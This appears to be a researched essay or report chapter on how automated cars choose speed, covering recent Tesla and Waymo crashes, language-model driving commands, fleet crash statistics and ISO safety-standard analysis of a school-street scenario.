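The accelerator is the strongest speed command in a supervised car because it overrides the software's choice of speed. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a resident. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives its preliminary findings in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The driver had engaged FSD, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) on a residential street with a limit of 30 mph (48 km/h). It left the road when it went straight on at a junction where it had to turn right.

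After a Tesla crashed into a Texas home, the driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to the Associated Press (2026). He also said he had passed out, and his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Notebookcheck reports that he faces a manslaughter charge. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the car's data show how the pedal moved but not why he pressed it.

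If the findings are right, the software did not choose the speed, but that doesn't settle whether it should have obeyed the pedal. A driver may need full power to get off a railway crossing or out of the path of a lorry, and may see a danger that the cameras miss. Software that ignored the pedal in those situations could kill someone. But drivers almost never need full acceleration towards the end of a residential street to escape danger. A car that already uses maps and cameras to drive could limit power there and obey the pedal elsewhere. Assigning responsibility after a crash does not protect the person inside the house, but such a limit would help, including when a driver faints or presses the wrong pedal.

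### "I'm in a hurry"

A passenger without pedals needs another way to make a request, and the most natural one is speech. *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes Talk2Drive, a system that researchers at Purdue University and their colleagues tried on a real car. It gives a language model the person's words and information about the surroundings, and the model writes a short program that sets driving parameters such as the target speed. The system can handle a direct command to drive faster and an indirect one, such as a remark about being in a hurry.

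The researchers tested the system in motorway, junction and parking scenarios and counted how often a human took over. Talk2Drive reduced takeovers, and adding a memory of each person's preferences reduced them by up to a further 65.2 per cent. This is good evidence that the system understood what people wanted, but much weaker evidence of safety, because a person in a hurry may be content with a drive that frightens a cyclist.

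*LaMPilot* (2023), by Ma, Cui and colleagues, restricts the language model to combining ready-made driving functions into a program. In a simulator, GPT-4 with human feedback completed 92.7 per cent of its tasks and had a collision rate of 0.9 per cent. Language models have improved greatly since then, so deciding how much a correctly understood request should be able to change is probably now a larger problem than misunderstanding the passenger.

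One option is to limit how much a passenger's words can change the weight on progress. In the PDM-Closed example with the cyclist, a translator limited to weights between 5 and 20 could give a hurried passenger a rougher ride but could never make the car pass too close to the cyclist. On another street, though, the close pass might start at a weight of 12 instead of 25. It is safer to let the words affect only the choice among paths that have already passed the safety test, because then no wording can make the car take a path that failed it.

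The car can still hurry in useful ways, such as by accelerating and braking harder. Suppose it stops 20 times on a 10-kilometre city trip and normally speeds up and slows down at 1.5 m/s². Doing both at 3 m/s² would save 2.3 seconds each time it speeds up to 50 km/h and 2.3 seconds each time it stops, or about a minute and a half over the trip. Driving the same distance on an open road at 60 km/h instead of 50 would save two minutes. The passenger who asked the car to hurry is the one who feels the harder acceleration and braking. The car would have to keep the gentler braking when another vehicle is close behind.

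### Should the car match traffic that is speeding?

Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and everyone else is doing 60. Lambert argues that nobody wants a robot that sticks to the limit in such traffic. Tesla's *Article 39* similarly asks European regulators for an exemption that would let the car, in certain cases, exceed the detected limit to drive at a speed appropriate for the surrounding traffic. The argument for obeying a request to keep up is that a slow car invites tailgating and risky overtaking, and its passengers may feel unsafe.

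Those dangers are real, but the evidence on speed differences suggests they matter little here. A car driving at 50 when traffic is moving at 60 is well within the range where the Indiana study found hardly any change in risk. But under the power model, speeding up to 60 roughly doubles the risk of a fatal crash.

Cars that keep to the limit may also slow everyone else. If a fifth of the cars on that road did 50 and the rest still did 60, the average would fall to 58 km/h, and the power model would predict 13 per cent fewer fatal crashes. This assumes that the other drivers don't overtake more, though on a single-lane road many would have to slow down. Matching traffic has the opposite effect. Since Tesla's software uses past data from other Teslas to choose its speed, cars that speed now could help make speeding look normal later.

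A car has a better reason to watch other traffic when it is unsure of the limit. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, says Tesla's contextual setting adapts to other vehicles when the limit the system has detected is uncertain or inaccurate. If a car on a motorway reads a 30 sign that belongs to an exit road, and every vehicle around it is doing 100, the sign probably doesn't apply, and braking to 30 would be far more dangerous than carrying on. The speed of the other traffic is evidence of what the limit is, but it can't justify exceeding a limit the car has read correctly, which Tesla's broader wording would allow.

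An automated driving system should refuse a passenger's request to keep up with speeding traffic. It can offer to take the slower lane, leave a larger gap and let others pass, or choose a road with a higher limit. A supervising driver can still press the accelerator, but is responsible for doing so.

### The passenger with a medical emergency

The hardest request to refuse comes from a passenger who tells a robotaxi that she is having a stroke and must get to hospital. Suppose the trip is 10 kilometres, and each minute of delay raises her chance of dying by one percentage point, a figure invented for the example. Driving at a steady 60 km/h instead of 50 gets her there two minutes sooner and raises her chance of survival by two percentage points, or 1 in 50. At the average US death rate, the added risk of killing anyone is about 1 in 14 million under the power model, so her gain is roughly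 270,000 times the added risk.

By the same calculation, going faster isn't worth it for a passenger who is merely late. The two minutes she would save are worth 73 cents at the federal rate, while the added risk costs about a dollar.

False claims are a weaker reason to refuse than they seem, as long as the extra speed is small. Even if only one claim in 1,000 were genuine, the expected gain in the example would still be about 270 times the expected loss.

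Several other objections are stronger. The power model describes ordinary traffic, so it doesn't cover running red lights or racing past parked vans. An ADS may never have been tested above the speed limit, and its sensors may not see far enough for the higher speed. The people who bear the risk have not agreed to it, although most might accept a modest exception, since any of them could one day be the patient. A car is also often the wrong help, because a patient whose heart has stopped needs treatment where she is, and arriving two minutes sooner does not replace that.

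The car should first offer help that doesn't make anyone else less safe. It can connect the passenger to the emergency services, head for the nearest suitable hospital, take the quickest route, and accelerate harder if her condition allows. An ambulance might meet the car on the way. There is still a strong case for some extra speed, because the minutes saved add up. A reasonable rule would let a person at the operating company, after speaking to her, permit a small, fixed amount of extra speed on roads without pedestrians where the car can still stop within the distance it can see. That person could filter out most false claims, and the company would be responsible for the decision.

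Unlike the speed-first program in Kamm's ambulance case, this limited exception relaxes only the speed limit and keeps the rule that protects pedestrians. If no person is available to authorise the exception, the car should stay within the limit, because otherwise any passenger could make it speed by saying the right words.

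## What do crashes and fleet records show?

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car was empty, so the software alone had set the speed, which was well below the limit on that stretch of road.

### The Santa Monica collision

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 a.m., the robotaxi let a passenger out in front of the school, turned left into 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed the road quickly through the gap between it and a large SUV. The robotaxi braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

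The speed limit there was 25 mph (40 km/h), but a 15 mph (24 km/h) school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* says the company's car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

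NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in the seconds before the girl appeared, given the nearby school, the time of day and the children about. NHTSA is also examining whether Waymo's cars obey posted speed limits around schools, the same issue as in the petition about Tesla's robotaxis. In NHTSA's summary, the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB, working from video, describes a queue of cars. Either way, cars standing beside a school at drop-off time are a fairly clear sign that children may be getting out.

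Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding in a 15 mph zone because it was doing 17 mph soon after leaving it, but that doesn't follow, since the car had just turned from a stop sign and may still have been gaining speed. If it left the zone at exactly 15 mph, it needed an acceleration of about 0.9 m/s² to reach 17 mph before it began to react, which is gentler than an ordinary start from a traffic light. The NTSB has so far published only preliminary findings, which don't give the car's speed inside the zone or a probable cause.

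### Waymo's attentive human

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo compares its software with a model driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Waymo runs both through simulated emergencies that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light. The software has to do at least as well as the model driver in each group of similar emergencies.

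The model has two parts, a response time and an evasive manoeuvre, both based on research into human drivers. The simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps whichever turns out best, while a real driver would have to choose without knowing the result. Kusano and colleagues say that nobody drives as well as the model all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model prevented 84 per cent of the serious injury risk when responding to someone else's mistake.

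The standard therefore requires fast reactions, and the Santa Monica figures give an idea of how fast. If the robotaxi and the model driver both brake at 7 m/s², the model driver hits the girl at 14 mph, rather than the robotaxi's 6, by starting to brake only 0.3 seconds later. If the computer took 0.2 seconds to react, as in the earlier braking examples, the model driver took about half a second. An average human needs about one second and would have hit the girl at the full 17 mph.

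However, Waymo's comparison starts when the emergency begins, with the model driver "in this same situation" and already travelling at 17 mph. Because both drivers have the same approach speed, the comparison doesn't test whether a careful person would have been driving that fast beside the queue, so it can't answer NHTSA's question about caution. On the assumptions above, the model driver would have stopped in time from 12 mph (19 km/h), even with slower reactions than the robotaxi's.

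### Would a slightly slower car have stopped?

By the impact-speed formula given earlier, a fixed distance of steady braking always takes the same amount off the square of the speed. Waymo's figures give that amount, in mph squared:

17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

A car stops within the same distance if its speed is below about 15.9 mph (the square root of 253). The table gives the same calculation for other speeds.

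| Speed before braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 15 mph (24 km/h) | stops short |
| 17 mph (27 km/h) | 6 mph (10 km/h) |
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 12 mph (19 km/h) |
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 19 mph (31 km/h) |

If the 15 mph zone had extended a little further and the car had obeyed it, the car would probably have stopped before reaching the girl. At 25 mph, which was legal, it would have hit her at more than three times the actual impact speed. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said that Waymos, unlike many human drivers, obey the limit in school zones, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. The table supports him, but it also supports driving slower than 17 mph.

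The sum leaves out several things:

- A slower car covers less ground before its brakes act. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the threshold rises slightly, to about 16.1 mph.
- Waymo gives rounded speeds and says "under" 6 mph. If the impact was at 5 mph, the threshold is 16.2 mph.
- Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the deceleration isn't steady.
- The girl was moving. She came from the car's left and was hit by its right side, so she had almost cleared its path. A car that arrived a fraction of a second later might have missed her without stopping.

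The first two points slightly raise the speed from which the car could have stopped. The last also favours a slower car in this case, but largely by luck, because the same delay could put a car in front of a different child.

Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than two seconds per 100 metres. That delay is worth accepting outside a school at half past eight, particularly for a car with nobody in it. The delay would be larger if the car slowed for every parked vehicle in the city, so the time of day and the school matter. The software had access to both facts before the girl appeared.

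### A braking delay in Tempe

The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car also depended on a decision made before the emergency, in this case about braking. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* includes the crash of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver on board struck a woman walking a bicycle across the road.

Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there, so they programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency. In that second, either the software was supposed to confirm the danger or the safety driver was to take over. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

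One second of braking at 7 m/s² takes 25 km/h off a car's speed. Slowing from 63 to 38 km/h cuts an adult pedestrian's risk of death from about one in three to about one in 50, according to Monfort and Mueller's curve. The woman might also have had time to get out of the way.

Needless braking jolts passengers and can cause a rear-end collision. But the delay was a poor trade unless false alarms were extremely common. Suppose that only one alarm in 1,000 is real, and that each false one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an injury. Braking hard at every alarm would then cause about 0.01 injuries for each real emergency. These numbers are invented, but a delay that lets the car hit a pedestrian at 63 km/h would have to prevent a great many jolts to be worthwhile.

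A car that often has trouble identifying objects can also drive more slowly. During a one-second delay, it travels 17 metres at 63 km/h and 8 metres at 30 km/h.

### Driving past stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. NHTSA opened an investigation that October after an incident in Georgia. Because Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

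The cause was a conflict between two of the car's goals. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software is designed to avoid holding up certain priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the car predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was in the bus's way and moved off to let the bus through.

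In rulebook terms, keeping out of the way had come to rank above staying stopped for the children. Waymo's fix stopped the car from prioritizing movement in that situation. The company installed it on all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025 and formally issued a recall in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

The lack of collisions when Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses is weak evidence that the passings were safe. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 passings by mid-January 2026. Schools in Atlanta had recorded six. Thirty passings without a collision are compatible with a collision risk as high as one in ten per passing. In one of the Austin cases, the car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

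Some of the violations came after the fix. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

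Changing how the car ranks its goals can't prevent this kind of mistake, because the car acted on false information. A safer rule would make the car wait whenever its own cameras show a stop arm, whatever the assistant says. The other drivers' behaviour shows that passing school buses is a human problem too, although a software flaw can recur across thousands of cars.

Waymo could also have stopped driving near schools at the start and end of the day until it had solved the problem. Authorities in Texas asked it to, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. The safety engineer Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, called this "clearly prioritizing operations over safety". Riggs, who looked into the Austin cases, told KQED that in some of them the cars weren't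 entirely at fault. He also expected software patches to keep the fleet from repeating an error.

The record so far supports Koopman. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 cars to find out whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The agency has not yet established why, and remote assistants' errors may account for some of them. Even so, pausing for a few hours on school days would have cost Waymo some fares, whereas continuing put children at risk.

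### When stopping is dangerous

A car in doubt should not always stop, because stopping on a fast road can kill people. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes two fatal crashes from October 2025 in which a Tesla stopped on a motorway at night and another vehicle ran into it. One was in Seminole County, Florida, at about 9:25 p.m. The other was in Mesa, Arizona, at 3 a.m., where a heavy pickup hit the stopped car.

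Nobody has confirmed that Tesla's software stopped either car. The news site Electrek linked the software to the crashes by matching them to redacted reports that Tesla had filed with regulators. Those reports suggest that driver assistance was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. The driver could have switched it off and braked, or the car could have stopped because the driver had stopped responding.

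Stopping in a lane of fast traffic is clearly dangerous. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 100 metres to stop. At night, a driver may not realise until too late that the car ahead is stationary. Pulling onto the shoulder is much safer than stopping in a lane, and slowing gradually with hazard lights on gives drivers behind more warning.

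Waymo has had the opposite fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road, even when the lane might be impassable. Driving into deep water endangers the passengers, but stopping suddenly endangers both them and the people in vehicles behind. The right choice depends on the depth of the water and the distance to the vehicle behind, so a fixed rule to always stop or always keep moving wouldn't work.

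In a city, a stopped car is more often a nuisance than a danger. Many of Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, and the company had to suspend its service. But stationary robotaxis do get hit. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analysed crash reports from every US operator and found that driverless cars were stationary in 65 per cent of their same-direction sideswipes, compared with 6 per cent for human-driven cars. The reports don't show how many of those stops were unnecessary.

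### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

Individual crashes show how a design can fail, but not how often. The best evidence on frequency comes from Waymo, which publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

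| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58. The Waymo count could be low by chance, but even nine crashes would have been 84 per cent fewer than 58.

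Waymo's researchers calculated the human figures from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have higher crash rates. They also raised the human injury figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

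The improvement varies greatly between types of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

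The figures for pedestrians and cyclists are the most relevant to who bears the risk. Hölzer worried that a fleet could protect its passengers and leave people outside the car worse off. In Waymo's data, injury crashes have fallen at least as steeply for pedestrians and cyclists as for road users in general.

Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, another vehicle runs into the Waymo, if Waymo's cars resemble the driverless fleet that Jang studied, which was mostly Waymo's. In that fleet's more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it. Jang acknowledges that sudden braking by driverless cars could help explain the imbalance. But he sees no sign that unusual stopping causes it, because the driverless cars in these crashes were no more likely than human-driven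 ones to be stationary when hit.

### How fair is the comparison?

Waymo has an interest in the result, and its own staff did the analysis. They used crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and they publish the data so that others can repeat the calculation. In its own 2026 comparison, the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, according to Jang. That is a smaller reduction than Waymo's 82 per cent for injuries, but the institute's figure includes many crashes in which nobody was hurt.

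Insurance claims show the same pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for human drivers in general, and 90 per cent lower than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features. The second comparison matters because Waymo's cars are new, which might have explained some of their advantage.

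A more serious problem is that about half of driverless crashes involve a car with nobody in it, which removes some of the people who could have been hurt. Among crashes above a set level of severity, Jang found that somebody was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless ones and 66 per cent of the human ones. When he counted only driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44 per cent. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which they deploy have also fallen, by 82 per cent.

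A rough calculation shows how much these doubts could matter. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected from human drivers.

| Assumption | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|
| Waymo's published comparison | 82% |
| No allowance for unreported human crashes | 74% |
| Waymo's injury crashes raised to match Jang's figure for occupied cars | 72% |
| Both changes | 59% |

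The last row is deliberately harsh on Waymo, since many human crashes go unreported, but it still shows a large advantage. It is clearer that Waymo's cars reduce injuries than how many they have prevented. Waymo said in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injury, assuming at least one injured person in each crash prevented. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, its data give about 510.

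Other weaknesses are harder to quantify. The human mileage data don't record the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo counts a serious injury only once a police report confirms it, so some recent cases may be missing. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when two drivers collide while swerving around a stopped robotaxi. Police data likewise don't count a human driver whose car wasn't touched, but a robotaxi that stops in odd places may cause more of these crashes than a human driver does.

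The companies also write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang used a language model to identify from these descriptions which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes where the recorded contact points indicated that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, the model's answer matched only seven times. He attributes the mismatches to the wording of the reports, and based his own rear-end figures on the contact points.

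The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones. This is the right benchmark for judging whether robotaxis make a city's streets safer than they are today. A sober, attentive driver who switched to a robotaxi would gain less safety, but Waymo says it can't calculate how much less because nobody knows how many miles such drivers drive.

The results also do not extend to other conditions or companies. They exclude motorways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison, and the cities involved get hardly any snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars stay on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Most other operators do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

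Some of the advantage may come from driving more slowly. Waymo designs its cars to follow the speed limit, which many human drivers don't, but its data don't separate the effect of speed from that of better attention. If, hypothetically, Waymo's cars drove 10 per cent slower than human drivers on the same streets, the power model would predict 19 per cent fewer injury crashes. Most of the 82 per cent reduction would still have to come from something else, such as never being drunk or distracted. A safe record at lawful speeds is therefore no evidence that the same cars would be safe at higher speeds.

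### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage says little about them. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. Suppose that a fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, and that deaths happen at random at a rate r per mile. The chance that it drives m miles without a death is

e^(−rm)

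To be 95 per cent confident that the fleet beats the human rate, we need this chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

e^(−rm) = 0.05, so m = ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

If r is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, m is about 250 million miles. Across the range of US death rates, m is between 214 and 272 million miles.

The fleet has to drive all 250 million miles without a death, including deaths that other people cause, because the human rate counts those too. One death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles, and two raise it to about 525 million. A safer fleet can easily fail by bad luck. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving the 250 million miles without a death.

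Waymo's cars have now driven more than 250 million miles, but the company doesn't claim to have shown that they cause fewer deaths. It groups deaths with serious injuries and says its cars haven't driven far enough to test them separately.

The national rate isn't quite the right comparison either. It includes motorways and rural roads, which Waymo's comparison doesn't cover. It also counts a death once even if two vehicles were involved, whereas a fleet's record includes every fatal crash that one of its cars is in. If the average death involved 1.5 vehicles, the equivalent human rate would be 1.8 per 100 million miles, and about 166 million death-free miles would be enough. Because of this difference in counting, Waymo counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes when it compares its record with the human figures.

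Measuring the effect of a change in the cars' speed takes far more driving. Suppose Waymo raised its average speed by 10 per cent, and the power model correctly predicted 21 per cent more injury crashes. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual standard of significance, the company would need nearly 600 million miles at each speed, or more than four times everything it had driven by June 2026. A fleet that started at the human death rate would need about 7.5 billion miles at each speed to detect the predicted 46 per cent rise in deaths. If a company relied on its crash record to find out that a speed setting was too fast, there would be about 80 extra injury crashes or 40 extra deaths before it knew.

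## What do engineering safety standards require?

A company has to judge whether its cars drive too fast before it has hundreds of millions of miles of crash data, and engineering standards describe how. The best known come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and following them is mostly voluntary. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, note that the car industry, unlike other industries where lives are at stake, has never had to meet its own safety standards to put vehicles on US roads. Philip Koopman is an engineer who helped write the safety standard UL 4600, and William Widen is a law professor.

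Suppose a self-driving car passes parked cars outside a school at 40 km/h on a weekday morning because its objective gives too much weight to progress. Six standards are relevant to this car, but none sets a maximum speed or a single level of acceptable risk.

| Standard | Edition | What it covers | Central requirement | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Faults in electronics and software | Rate each hazard and match the rigour of development to the rating | Targets for hardware failures only |
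| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Harm from a system that works as designed | Find what triggers dangerous behaviour and show that the remaining risk is acceptable | Worked examples only |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Vehicles that drive without human supervision | Write a safety case | The company defines acceptable risk |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | Automated driving as a whole | Set risk criteria and gather evidence that the system meets them | Worked examples only |
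| IEEE 2846 | First, 2022 | Safety models used in automated driving | State the assumptions about other road users | Kinds of assumption, without values |
| ISO 39003 | First, 2023 | Ethical questions in vehicle design | None, as it is only guidance | None |

### Rating a fault under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a sensor that fails or software that departs from its specification. Engineers list the dangerous situations a malfunction could cause and rate each one on three scales:

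- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may well not survive).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how common the driving situation is. E3 means 1 to 10 per cent of driving time, and E4 means more.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3. At C3, fewer than 90 per cent of drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm.

A table in the standard turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). If none of the ratings is zero, adding them gives the same result as the table. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For a lower total, the company's ordinary quality management is enough.

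A software bug that stops the car from slowing down when it enters a school street could kill a child, so the severity is S3. If such streets make up a few per cent of the car's driving, the exposure is E3. If a supervising driver would usually notice and brake, the controllability might be C2, for a total of 8 and level B. A robotaxi has no such driver and a child can't be relied on to jump clear, so the controllability rating becomes C3 and the level rises to C. The higher level means stricter design, review and testing, and a suggested limit of one dangerous random hardware failure per 10 million hours.

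Koopman and Widen (2024) warn in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that controllability is an awkward concept for a vehicle with no human driver. They add that engineers who follow ISO 26262 normally treat each hazard separately and don't have to add up the risk of the whole vehicle. The exposure scale is a further problem. If the car spends less than 1 per cent of its time on streets like the school street, exposure drops to E2 and the level falls back to B, although a child who steps out there is in just as much danger.

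None of this helps much if the car speeds because of its objective. ISO 26262 applies to faults, such as a typing error that changes a specified collision penalty from 10 points to 0.1. If an engineer chose 0.1 on purpose, the software follows its specification, which the standard assumes is safe. ISO is working on a third edition, which the consultancy Omnex (2026) expects in the second quarter of 2028.

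### When the car works as designed

ISO 21448 fills this gap by covering the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from two kinds of shortcoming. One is a limit on what the technology can do, such as a camera that can't see through fog. The other is an incomplete or unsuitable specification. ISO's example is a cruise control that follows too closely because nobody fully specified the distance it should keep. An objective that leaves out hidden pedestrians is also an incomplete specification.

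The standard applies to everything from simple driver assistance to full automation. It also covers mistakes by remote staff that affect the car's decisions, such as the wrong answer that sent a Waymo past a school bus in Austin. It includes misuse that a company could reasonably foresee but excludes deliberate abuse. If a company offers a "hurry" setting, a passenger who chooses it is not misusing the car, so the company has to analyse the danger that the setting adds.

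### The school street, step by step

Engineers start the analysis from the specification, which in this case has the planner drive at the 40 km/h limit unless its sensors detect someone in the way. They then trace how this behavior could hurt a person.

| Term in ISO 21448 | On the school street |
|---|---|
| Insufficiency of specification | The objective penalises collisions only with people the sensors can see |
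| Triggering condition | At 8:30 a.m., parked cars hide children on the pavement |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car continues at 40 km/h |
| Hazardous event | A child steps out 8 metres ahead |
| Harm | The car hits the child at 23 km/h |

The impact speed assumes the same computer reaction time and braking as the earlier examples. At 30 km/h, the car would have stopped after 6.6 metres.

Engineers can set a hazard aside if people can generally control it or it can't injure anyone. Neither is true here, so the company needs an acceptance criterion, a test that the remaining risk must meet. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the main ways to justify one. A company can compare its car with human drivers or with an existing system that people already accept. It can compare the added risk with people's natural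 risk of death. Or it can reduce the risk until further reduction would be unreasonably difficult or expensive, a principle called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable").

Suppose the company chooses human drivers, who seriously injure one child per 25 million kilometres on such streets at these hours. It wants to do twice as well, so its criterion is one serious injury per 50 million kilometres. (These figures and the probabilities below are invented.)

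Under ISO 21448, the distance the car would have to drive without any such event comes from the formula used earlier for deaths. At 95 per cent confidence, it is about 3 ÷ A, where A is the acceptable rate. That comes to 150 million kilometres, all driven past schools in the morning, which is about a third of the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. The test would also expose children to a car that had not yet been shown to be safe.

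The company can instead count how often the car passes parked cars too fast, whether or not a child appears. To find an acceptable rate for that, it divides A by the chance that one such pass ends in a serious injury:

acceptable rate of fast passes = A ÷ (P₁ × P₂ × P₃)

| Probability | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | A child steps out close in front of the car | 1 in 100,000 |
| P₂ | Neither the car nor the child then avoids a collision | 1 in 2 |
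| P₃ | The collision causes a serious injury | 1 in 10 |

The last value is close to Monfort and Mueller's estimate for an adult at this impact speed. Multiplying the three values gives one serious injury per 2 million fast passes. The acceptable rate is then one fast pass per 25 kilometres of school street, and the car has to drive only 75 kilometres without one to show that it meets this rate.

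A test this short is practical, but the required distance depends on the three probabilities. If children step out ten times as often as the company assumed, it rises to 750 kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues add that such probabilities can depend on the car itself, so a company can't always reuse figures from an older model.

The 3 ÷ A rule also assumes that dangerous events happen randomly and independently, but a flawed objective makes the car pass too fast whenever the same conditions occur. This car would probably fail in the first kilometre on a weekday morning, but it could complete all 75 kilometres on a Sunday without showing the flaw. Route and time therefore matter more than distance, and ISO 21448 requires the tests to cover the relevant range of situations.

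### Fixing the car and testing it again

When the car fails its test, the engineers change the design and go back to the start of the analysis. They could cap its speed at 30 km/h beside parked cars near schools, or revise the objective to account for people who might be hidden. The new version then needs a new test, because extending the old one would give an unsafe car extra chances to pass.

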